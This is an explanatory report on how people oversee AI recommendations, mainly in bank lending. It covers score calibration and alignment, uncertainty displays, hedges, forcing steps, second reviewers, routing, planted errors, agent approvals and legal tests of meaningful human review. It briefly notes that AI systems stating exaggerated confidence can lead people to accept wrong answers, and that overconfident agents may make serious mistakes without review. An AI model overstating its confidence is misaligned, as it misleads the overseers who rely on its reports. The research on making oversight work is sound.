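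If both kinds of error are equally bad, he should approve doubtful applicants with a score of 60% and decline doubtful applicants with a score of 80%. If he also approves everyone he is hopeful about, he makes 144 right decisions. But hardly anyone would think of using a score that way. If he lets a score of 80% overcome his doubts but not a score of 60%, as would be natural, he makes 134 right decisions. He would make 140 by approving everybody, as the AI recommends.

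The condition that fails here is called alignment. It requires that if both the AI and the officer are at least as hopeful about one kind of applicant as about another, the first kind repays at least as often. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that without alignment, a reviewer who gives more trust to higher scores may be unable to make the best decisions, however well calibrated the scores are. With perfect alignment, such a reviewer can always make the best decisions.

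A bank could create alignment by calibrating the scores separately for each level of the officer's confidence. In the example, he would record his view first, then see 56% or 40% when he was doubtful and 64% or 90% when he was hopeful. Approving every applicant above 50% would then give the best result, but he would have to understand that the new score already includes his doubts. If he marked down a 56% because he felt unsure, he would count those doubts twice and decline people he should approve.

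The researchers analysed 15,063 existing predictions by 471 people to see whether alignment matters in practice. The four tasks included recognising a city from a photograph and detecting sarcasm. People with AI advice did better than people alone on all four tasks, but they did better than the AI alone only on the city task, where alignment was best. This fits the theory, but the tasks also differed in many other ways.

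### A card game with adjustable alignment

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later experiment by the same researchers. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. They stated their confidence, saw the AI's probability that the card was red, and could then change their guess. The study had 703 participants, including 302 who supplied data for adjusting the AI's scores.

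The AI was perfectly calibrated in the three main groups. The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards participants saw. In the worst-aligned group, the share of red among the visible cards tended to match the AI's score, even when the true share was higher or lower.

Among people whose first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. Part of that gap may arise simply because the AI has little to correct when its score suggests the same thing as the cards a person sees. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez note that people and the AI disagreed less often in the worst-aligned group.

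A fourth group, which provides a cleaner test, saw cards chosen in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but with scores that the researchers had recalibrated for different levels of human confidence. The worst violation of alignment fell from 20 percentage points to 12, but people chose the best colour only about 2 points more often. The evidence for that gain was strong only among those who had started with the best guess. So poor alignment seems to be a real problem, but the available remedy undoes little of the harm.

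### Why loan specialists did better with less information

Another remedy is to show the overseer less information. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested this in *Calibrated Coarsening* with 149 American loan specialists, who averaged 12 years of experience. The specialists reviewed real past applications and earned 10 cents for each correct decision to approve or decline. A model trained on about 300,000 applications estimated each applicant's probability of repaying on time.

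Every specialist made ten decisions with each of five displays. One display showed the full score from 0 to 100, three showed only whether the score was above a threshold of 30, 50 or 70, and the last showed no AI output.

| What the specialists saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| The full score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| No AI output | 68% |
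| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

The yes-or-no signal at 50 beat the full score by 4 percentage points, and specialists who saw the yes-or-no signal decided about 7% faster. The full score was not significantly better than no AI.

Less information can help because people combine the score with their own judgement badly. Suppose a specialist reads a file and thinks the applicant has a 35% chance of repaying, while the model's score is 55%. Both have used the same facts, and the model has used them better, so he should approve. If he treats the two estimates as independent evidence, he multiplies the odds:

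(0.35 ÷ 0.65) × (0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.66

Odds of 0.66 are a probability of about 40%, so he declines. If he instead learns only that the score is above 50, and that applicants who score above 50 repay 80% of the time on average, the odds become (0.35 ÷ 0.65) × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 2.2, a probability of about 68%, and he approves. He gives the weak recommendation more weight because the signal groups it with stronger ones.

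Showing only "above 50" instead of the exact score strengthens weak recommendations but weakens strong ones. If the score is 95% and the specialist's own estimate is 10%, the exact score would persuade him to approve, but "above 50" would not. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of file is. It was worthwhile in this experiment because the specialists gave their own judgement too much weight, and many of their mistakes were on files where a firmer recommendation would have helped.

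The threshold has to be set where the right decision changes. With equal rewards for right approvals and right refusals, specialists should approve above 50%, so they needed a threshold at 50 rather than "above 30" or "above 70". A bank that loses four times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one should approve only above 80%, so it would need its threshold there.

This is a problem for the hope that displayed uncertainty will improve oversight. "Above 50" amounts to "approve", with no indication of how sure the model is, yet it did better than the display that included the uncertainty. But the specialists had no information that the model lacked, and following it blindly would have made 82% of their decisions right. The best display was therefore the one that got them to defer most usefully. An officer who has information the model lacks, such as an employer's letter, needs to know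 whether the model was at 51% or 99%, and the yes-or-no signal hides that.

Exaggerated confidence can have a similar effect, though unlike a coarse signal it is false. Fregosi and colleagues cite work by Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people sometimes made better decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. Fregosi and colleagues warn that in demanding or high-stakes work, exaggerating confidence could make people accept more wrong answers.

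### Marked words, marked arguments and marked answers

When some claims in a long answer from a language model are much shakier than others, a single confidence score for the whole answer can't show which. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared uncertainty displays at three levels of detail. They asked 192 people eight hard medical questions and gave them an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could check an answer by opening its links or searching the web.

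One group saw no measure of uncertainty. A second saw one percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. A fourth saw individual words shaded in red, with darker shades for words to which the model had given a lower probability.

People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for the group that saw no uncertainty. Agreement rose about as much for wrong answers (from 52% to 57%) as for right ones (from 83% to 89%), so the shading made the answers more persuasive without helping people spot the wrong ones. One possible reason is that readers assume unshaded text is safe. But the probability of a word is not the probability that a claim is true. A model may assign a low probability to a word in a true sentence because a synonym would fit equally well, and a high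 probability to a false date.

The diagram did not increase agreement, but it reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without leaving the page. Some evidence supports this. People with the diagram searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong (34%) as when it was right (16%), while the search rates of people who saw no uncertainty information did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

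Participants had replaced independent sources with the model's own account of how sure it was, and their answers were no more accurate. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. The experiment used GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model whose uncertainty estimates were often too low, and better estimates might have helped more. The three displays also differed in how they estimated uncertainty, not only in their level of detail.

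For a bank, the fall in checking is the more worrying result. If an officer stops phoning employers because the screen breaks down the model's confidence so neatly, the bank loses the information most likely to expose an error.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Language models can also express doubt in words, and the wording strongly affects whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". A model that says "maybe" before answers that are right 60% of the time would lead people to disregard most of those answers.

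Whether a system expresses uncertainty in the first person also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is uncertainty, but..." did.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested whether it matters which answers are hedged. They showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle task in which a person described a piece and an AI chose and placed one. Participants could accept the move, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time, and most participants could not see the board.

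| What participants had to go on | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted right moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's usual message | 78% | 79% |
| A precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% |

With the usual message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped a lot without any mention of uncertainty, because participants could compare it with the person's request. Hedges helped further when the researchers, who knew the answers, placed them only on wrong moves.

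No real system could do that. When the hedges depended on the model's own uncertainty, 69% of them fell on wrong moves, hardly better than the 64% expected by chance. People accepted fewer wrong moves than with the description alone, but also fewer right ones. Out of 100 moves, 36 right and 64 wrong, they would respond wrongly to about 46, compared with 44 with the description alone. That difference is too small to mean much, and asking a needless question about a right move does less harm than accepting a wrong one, but the hedges brought no clear improvement.

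The recorded moves came from GPT-4.1. Poelitz and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and found that uncertainty only weakly predicted errors in all three models. When the board contained several similar pieces, the models made many more mistakes, but their uncertainty barely rose.

### When a confident system is wrong

People can learn to correct for a misleading score if they find out whether the answers were right. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), Li and Steyvers had 200 people each judge whether an AI's answers were right over 50 rounds. The AI's stated confidence was the only useful information they had, and after each round they learned whether their judgement was correct. People with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten.

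Another group used an AI that was more often right when its confidence was low. Even after 30 rounds of practice, 44% of them did little or no better than chance. Most people can evidently learn that "90%" means a lower chance of being right, but many struggle to drop the assumption that higher confidence means the AI is more likely to be right. That is a problem for the doubtful officer in the alignment example, who would have to drop this assumption for some of his files.

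The task was also unusually easy to learn. Someone who used the scores perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, which few real scores would allow, and feedback was immediate. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin, which found that a model's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its predictions, but that the accuracy people had observed had more effect on whether they accepted those predictions. A loan officer who waits years for outcomes sees little evidence of a model's accuracy and has to rely mostly on its stated confidence.

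Before showing confidence scores to its officers, a bank could use past files to check whether the model's wrong answers got lower scores than its right ones. It could also have officers decide some low-score files without the AI and compare their accuracy with the model's. If the officers do no better, a low score should lead them to ask for more documents instead of overriding the model.

Even when a score passes both tests, a reviewer who checks only low-confidence cases will miss the errors made with high confidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with informative scores, an officer who read the 200 files with the lowest scores and corrected every error in them would still miss 40 errors, all with a confidence of 90% or more. A less informative score leaves a larger share of the errors undetected, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did on financial documents.

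The officer will not open most of those files. If he opens one and disagrees with the model, the high score gives him a reason to back down, as it did for people who had solved a logic puzzle correctly and then gave up their answer. A bank that wants to catch such errors has to make its officers read some high-score files and decide on each one before seeing its score.

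## How do written reasons and displayed uncertainty compare with other techniques?

A bank could require its officers to decide before they see the model's answer. It could also change what the screen shows, train officers to expect errors, bring in a second officer, or send only some files to a person. Researchers have measured the effects of several of these techniques separately for right and wrong AI outputs, but nobody appears to have done so for written reasons.

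### Deciding before seeing the advice

Hospitals use cognitive forcing steps, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", to make doctors think before they settle on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people decide how far to follow an AI from a general view of how good it is, and rarely weigh each recommendation.

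Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they tried to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient to remove.

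| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that people were right on about 72% of the meals it got right when they had immediate advice, and 67% with a forcing step. This drop offset most of the gain from correcting the AI's errors. Even with a forcing step, people did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

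The trade-off follows from a simple formula. If the AI is right on a share p of cases, and people end up right on a share x of those cases and a share y of the rest, then

final accuracy = p × x + (1 − p) × y

When the AI is right 75% of the time, a one-point drop in the share of its correct decisions that reviewers keep cancels a three-point rise in the share of its errors that they correct. When the AI is right 95% of the time, the same drop cancels a 19-point rise. The better the AI, the more selectively a technique has to prompt overrides to improve decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right 75% of the time, an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

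Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing steps, so their experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and found the forcing steps more complex than immediate advice. A bank can require its officers to use a system they dislike, but the officers may look for ways around it.

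The steps also helped some people more than others. When participants had to get both the ingredient and its replacement right, only those who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly on the AI's errors. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* similarly reports that, among people who solved puzzles with a chatbot, those who enjoy deep thinking rejected its wrong answers more often.

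An earlier experiment found nearly the opposite. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), 1,156 people predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release, and 732 predicted whether borrowers would default. Some saw no advice, and others saw a risk estimate presented in different ways, such as with an explanation or filled in as the default answer. People who made their own prediction, then saw the estimate and predicted again, did best in both settings.

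But people in every group were poor at judging their own accuracy and the tool's, and they did not rely on the tool more when it was more accurate. They also used it in racially biased ways. Deciding first therefore improved their predictions without making them better at recognising the tool's mistakes. People in the meal experiment did correct more mistakes, but their decisions were no better overall.

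### When advice appears only after a disagreement

More recent work tests a variant that saves reviewers some effort. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, as border staff do. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs. In one experiment, 86 people saw the AI's answer beside some pairs. For other pairs, they decided first and saw its answer only if it differed from theirs. The table converts the results to 1,000 decisions.

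| | Advice beside the photographs | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors left in place | 21 | 28 |
| Errors where the AI was right | 56 | 40 |
| Right decisions | 923 | 932 |

The difference in correct decisions was not statistically significant. But when the AI was wrong, people did significantly worse if they saw its advice only after disagreeing with it. They corrected about 47 of its 75 errors, compared with 54 when its answer was always visible. In 19 of the 28 cases they left uncorrected, the person had independently made the same mistake as the AI, so no disagreement prompted them to reconsider.

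Letting people choose when to see advice didn't improve accuracy either. In another of the experiments, 80 people asked for the AI's answer on 27% of pairs. They followed it more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically, but were no more accurate overall.

*Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper on two laboratory experiments, found that teams made better decisions when they received advice earlier, because they adopted it more readily. Teams that received it earlier also put less effort into making sense of the problem together. A bank that only wants accurate decisions from a good model may do well to show officers the model's answer early. If the bank also wants to find out when the model fails, it needs officers who have thought about the case themselves.

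### What a first judgement shows that a later reason cannot

Writing a reason can be a forcing step too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists asking people why they accept or reject a suggestion as one such step. But an officer usually writes the reason after seeing the output, which may already have shaped his thinking.

Suppose two officers each record a decision before seeing the model's output, one "decline" and the other "approve". The model's output is "decline", and both officers accept it and write "income too irregular". Their written reasons are identical, so they don't show that only the second officer changed her mind. She may not realise how much the model influenced her, so she might not mention it even if she writes honestly.

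First judgements also show how often people defer to the model. If an officer initially disagrees with the model on 200 files out of 1,000 but overrides it on only 20, she defers nine times out of ten. That may be sensible if the model is much better than she is. Once the bank learns some of the outcomes, it can count how often she gave up a right answer and how often a wrong one, and compare her unaided accuracy with the model's.

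This evidence has a gap because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the first judgement and the advice agree. Such agreement can also seem more reassuring than it should. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, a researcher reports that people fail to account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. If the officer and the model both rely on the same forged payslip, their agreement is no evidence that the payslip is genuine.

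The main drawback of asking officers for a first judgement is time, because a serious one takes a full review of the file. If nothing depends on the first answer, an officer may also enter anything just to see the model's output. The bank could ask for first judgements on only a random sample of files and score them once it learns the outcomes. A written reason serves a different purpose because it can include facts that the model lacked, and it takes less time.

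### When the AI supplies the reason

Many AI systems now display their own reasons for a recommendation. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested how this affected 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts. The evaluators screened 48 real entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry. Evaluators were randomly assigned to see no recommendation, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with a written rationale.

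Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry when they had an AI recommendation, with or without a written rationale. The rationale made no significant difference when the AI recommended failing an entry on factual grounds. But on subjective criteria, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. The rationales influenced experts and non-experts alike.

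Following the AI more often did not lead to better decisions. A later conference paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions. It reports that evaluators in both AI groups did better than those without AI, but that those given rationales did no better than those given recommendations alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of that paper, in which only recommendations without rationales improved decision quality. In that version, rationales also led evaluators to reject more of the entries that an independent expert panel thought should advance.

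The two versions differ on whether explained recommendations are better than no AI, but in both, rationales made people follow the recommendations more often without improving their decisions. Decision quality here means agreement with the expert panel, which could have misjudged an unusual idea.

Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks. Evaluators who engaged more with a recommendation to fail an entry on factual grounds were more likely to override it, especially when it had a rationale. They may have been checking it more carefully. But the researchers note that the evaluators may also have been looking for ways to justify overriding the AI, so an organisation should not treat time spent on a page as proof that a reviewer is open-minded.

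Explanations can work well when people can check them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI answered 60% of them correctly. People who saw only its answer were right 48.5% of the time and corrected 27.5% of its errors. Those who also saw an explanation from a language model were right 72.5% of the time and corrected 47.5% of its errors.

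The explanations did not improve accuracy on visual puzzles. When Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve puzzles in stages, accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after people saw the AI's answer and was 49% after they saw an explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation. A plausible reason for the difference from the logic experiment is that readers can check each step of a logical argument against the question, while a fluent description of a visual pattern, or of a start-up's promise, is harder to test. The logic experiment was also small, with just 20 people in each group.

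An officer who writes his own reason for a decision may find that he has no good grounds for it. But if the screen shows him an explanation, he can agree with it before he has looked for grounds of his own.

The difference disappears if an AI drafts the officer's reason too. The draft could cite the applicant's income and debts and read much better than "benefits outweigh risk", even if the officer had only clicked "insert". An auditor could no longer spot careless reviews by their vague wording, and the officer would lose whatever benefit comes from putting his own thoughts into words.

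Software that drafts reasons can also recreate the effect of requiring a reason only for overrides. Suppose the bank asks for a reason either way, but its software drafts reasons only for accepting the model's output. With the figures from the earlier example, the officer's threshold for overriding would again rise from 50% to 60%. Drafting reasons for both choices would remove that bias, but the text would then not be evidence of what the officer thought. It would probably be safer for the officer to write his reason first and for the software to flag relevant facts in the file that he missed, though that too needs testing.

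### Warnings, training and planted errors

The easiest technique is to tell people that the AI can be wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in a medical setting and found that warnings reduced how much people adopted the AI's bias. This fits the earlier recruitment experiment, in which information about errors increased checking but a statement of responsibility did not.

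*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three techniques. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first on their own and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. One group saw a disclaimer that encouraged them to verify the advice, another saw uncertain words highlighted, and a third received guidance without a direct answer. A comparison group saw ordinary advice.

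The techniques reduced over-reliance, but they generally reduced useful reliance too. Only the disclaimer improved people's ability to follow good advice and reject bad advice, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and made people like the advice less. Guidance without an answer helped people stick with their own judgement when it was right, but they took significantly longer. In some cases, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice.

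The effect of a single warning may wear off, so an organisation could instead train people on cases where the AI failed. But feedback alone may not be enough. Green and Chen told one group the true outcome after every prediction. Of the groups that saw the risk estimates, it was the only one that did not reliably outperform people who didn't see them. Reviewers learn little from a single outcome when chance plays a large part. About one in five borrowers with a 20% risk of default will default, and those defaults don't mean the estimate was wrong. Reviewers would probably learn more from errors they could have spotted in the file.

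Planted errors extend such training into everyday work. In airport security, software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, and screeners learn afterwards whether they spotted them. A bank could similarly take past files with known outcomes, attach the kind of wrong recommendation its model sometimes makes, and mix them in with new files. It would tell the officer immediately afterwards whether he had caught the error, and stop the decision from affecting a real applicant.

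Planting errors deals with a problem that gets worse as AI improves. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as systems become more reliable, it may become harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee them. In the earlier example, where one output in ten was wrong, reading a file was worth 0.1 to the officer on average. If only one in a hundred is wrong, reading is worth 0.01. If the bank plants errors in nine of every 100 files, and catching one matters as much to the officer as catching a real error, the average value returns to about 0.1. At twenty minutes a file, reading the planted cases adds up to three hours of work per 100 files.

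Planting errors also lets the bank measure what share of errors an officer catches, which it otherwise rarely knows. If he finds 28 of 40 planted errors, his catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. The bank must also check how often he rejects correct recommendations, since an officer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

Unlike a weapon on an X-ray, however, a wrong loan recommendation may leave no visible sign in the file. The bank can also plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, so an officer who becomes good at finding mismatched payslips may still miss an unknown fault in the model. Researchers routinely script wrong AI advice to measure over-reliance, so planted errors are a proven way to measure checking. It is much less certain that they would keep loan officers alert for months.

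### A second reviewer

An organisation can add a second person instead of trying to make one person more careful. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's advice.

Suppose each of 1,000 loan files has two possible answers, a model is right on 80% of them, each officer is right on 70%, and their errors are independent. The procedure would then produce the following results.

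| | AI right (800 files) | AI wrong (200 files) |
|---|---|---|
| First officer is right | 560 | 140 |
| Files that go to a second officer | 240 | 140 |
| Final decision is right | 728 | 98 |

The bank makes 826 correct decisions, compared with 800 for the model alone and 700 for an officer alone. But it catches only 98 of the model's 200 errors, although either officer would have got 140 of those files right without the model. The model's answer in effect counts as one of three votes, so the bank catches an error only when both officers are right.

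Real data show the same pattern. Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to more than 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting false headlines. On average, it was right about 4.5 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice. It was 10 points more accurate than they were when the AI was right, but 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong.

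The procedure did better overall partly because people stick to their first answers. When correct AI advice contradicted their own judgement, they adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas a second person who judged the case independently sided with the AI 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people who saw the advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time.

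A second person had to look at between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the results depended heavily on that person's accuracy. When the first reviewer was among the least accurate third, the procedure beat AI advice by 17 points if the second came from the most accurate third, but did about a point worse than AI advice if the second was also from the least accurate third. On fake hotel reviews, which people can barely detect, the procedure did worse than AI advice with explanations.

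Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had given separately, so none of them knew that another person would look at the case. In an office, the second officer often sees the first one's signature, and each may rely on the other. If one careful officer misses 30% of errors, two who work independently, and who can each stop a bad decision, would together miss 9%. But suppose the first relaxes because a colleague will check, and misses 50%, while the second signs half of the files unread and checks the rest carefully. Together they would miss 32.5%, more than one careful officer working alone. Hiding the first officer's decision from the second would make it harder for the second to sign without checking, though the first could still relax.

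### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

A system can also use uncertainty to select which cases a person sees, which is called routing. It handles outputs with high confidence scores automatically and sends the rest to an overseer. In the earlier example of informative scores, the 200 least confident outputs contained 60 of the 100 errors. At twenty minutes a file, officers would need about 67 hours to review those 200, compared with 333 for all 1,000.

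Cohen and colleagues estimated what routing could achieve on their visual puzzles. They started with the answers of people who had seen the AI's probabilities, then substituted the AI's answer whenever its most probable option was far enough ahead of the next one. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%, but the share of AI errors corrected fell from 37.5% to about 31%. The researchers calculated this after the experiment, so it doesn't test how people would behave if they saw only the doubtful cases. It also helped that the AI was much better at these puzzles than people, who were right only about a quarter of the time without it.

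Routing improves decisions here by taking cases away from people who would have made the decisions worse. But nobody sees the model's confident errors, and there are 40 in the bank's example. A random check of 40 of the 800 confident files would find about two of them. That is enough to reveal a sudden rise in errors, but it does little for the applicants affected by the errors it misses. Confident errors may also share a cause. If the model has never learned to recognise a new kind of forged document, it might confidently approve every applicant who uses one.

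Sending disagreements to a second reviewer misses different errors than displaying uncertainty does, because a case goes through when the first reviewer and the AI make the same mistake. Combining the two methods would catch more errors, but only if people still judge some cases for themselves when the AI is confident.

Routing could also make requests for written reasons rarer, as they were in the antibiotic trial. If the bank asked only about the 200 doubtful files, officers would write a fifth as many reasons, for cases with more to explain. The bank would then combine the two remedies, using displayed uncertainty to choose the cases and written reasons to record how officers resolved them.

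### Approving what an agent does

AI agents make these choices more urgent because one task can involve hundreds of actions. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes three ways to oversee agents. People can set an agent's task and permissions beforehand, watch it while it works, or reconstruct afterwards what it did. An agent acts quickly and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread before anyone notices.

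Suppose an agent asks its user to approve 300 actions a day. At 20 seconds each, reviewing the requests would take 100 minutes, and writing a reason for each would take much longer. The user would be in a similar position to the doctors who dismissed medication alerts. A high approval rate would not show whether the user was still reading the requests.

Limits set in advance can reduce how often an agent requests approval. A user might let the agent read any file in one folder but require approval before it deletes something. Confidence scores could help identify other actions to check, but overconfident agents would make some of their worst mistakes without review. An action that is hard to reverse may therefore need to require approval even when the agent's confidence score is high.

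### Costs and measured effects

Many techniques change how much people rely on an AI without making them better at telling when it is right. The experimental conditions in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* differed in how often people followed the advice, but not in how well they told right advice from wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. They classed the techniques' effect as positive in seven studies, negative in five and absent in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so there is even less evidence on professional overseers.

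The percentages in the table come from different tasks and are not comparable between rows.

| Technique | Main cost | AI errors corrected | Final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Writing time on every case | No direct test with AI advice | 7 points fewer unnecessary antibiotics, where a guideline gave the answer |
| Displayed uncertainty | Effort to understand it; false reassurance | Mixed results | From no gain to a small one |
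| Forcing steps (Buçinca and colleagues) | Time; users' dislike | 27%, up from 8% | No significant change |
| Advice only after a disagreement (Kokje and colleagues) | A full first judgement on every case | About 62%, down from 72% | No significant change |
| AI rationales for innovation proposals (Lane and colleagues) | More persuasive wrong advice | Fewer, in the newest version | No better than recommendations alone |
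| AI explanations for logic questions (Cohen and colleagues) | Reading time | 47.5%, up from 27.5% | 72.5% right, up from 48.5% |
| Disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | Very little | Less over-reliance | Better reliance on one task of two |
| Planted errors | Time spent on cases already decided | A catch rate for planted cases only | Unknown |
| Independent second person (Berger and colleagues) | A second judgement on 22% to 49% of cases | 12 points lower accuracy when the AI was wrong | 4.5 points more accurate than with AI advice |
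| Routing by uncertainty (Cohen and colleagues) | Nobody sees confident errors | About 31%, down from 37.5% | 69.5% right, up from 60.5% |

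## What do laws require, and how can anyone check that a review was real?

Data-protection and AI laws already regulate human review, so a bank can't choose among these techniques on cost and accuracy alone. The main rules in the EU, the UK and California don't require that reviewers record their reasons or that systems show the uncertainty of their output in each case. Both ideas appear mostly in regulators' guidance.

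### The AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias.

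*Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The bank, not the developer, decides how many files an officer gets. Article 26 does require the bank to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Other articles come closer to requiring displayed uncertainty and written justification. Article 13 requires the developer's instructions to state how accurate the system is, but an overall figure does not help an officer decide which file to open. Article 86 entitles people affected by many high-risk decisions to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank that kept no record of the officer's reasons would have to reconstruct them to give that explanation.

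Article 14 does not apply yet because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems is ready, the one on quality management.

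### When a human decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Where the contract or consent exception applies, people can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

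A bank can stay outside Article 22 by having a person take part in each decision, but that person must do more than sign off on it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), quotes the EU guidelines, which require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority also cites an Austrian court ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

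The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores to banks. Eerste Kamer (2025), a paper from the Dutch senate, explains that under the ruling the process counts as automated if the decision on an application depends mainly on the score, even if a person makes the final decision. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for France's data protection authority, the CNIL, puts more emphasis on what the bank's employees did. It says they never contested the score, so their involvement was not meaningful. On either account, a bank whose officers never depart from a score will find it hard to argue that something else determined the outcome.

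Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify cases that do or do not qualify.

California's privacy regulations are more specific. A business avoids the rules on automated decisions only if its reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use automated decision technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

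All of these tests measure whether a person had a real influence on the decision, not whether the decision improved. Reviewer B in the first section might well pass them all, although his overrides left more errors than the system would have made alone.

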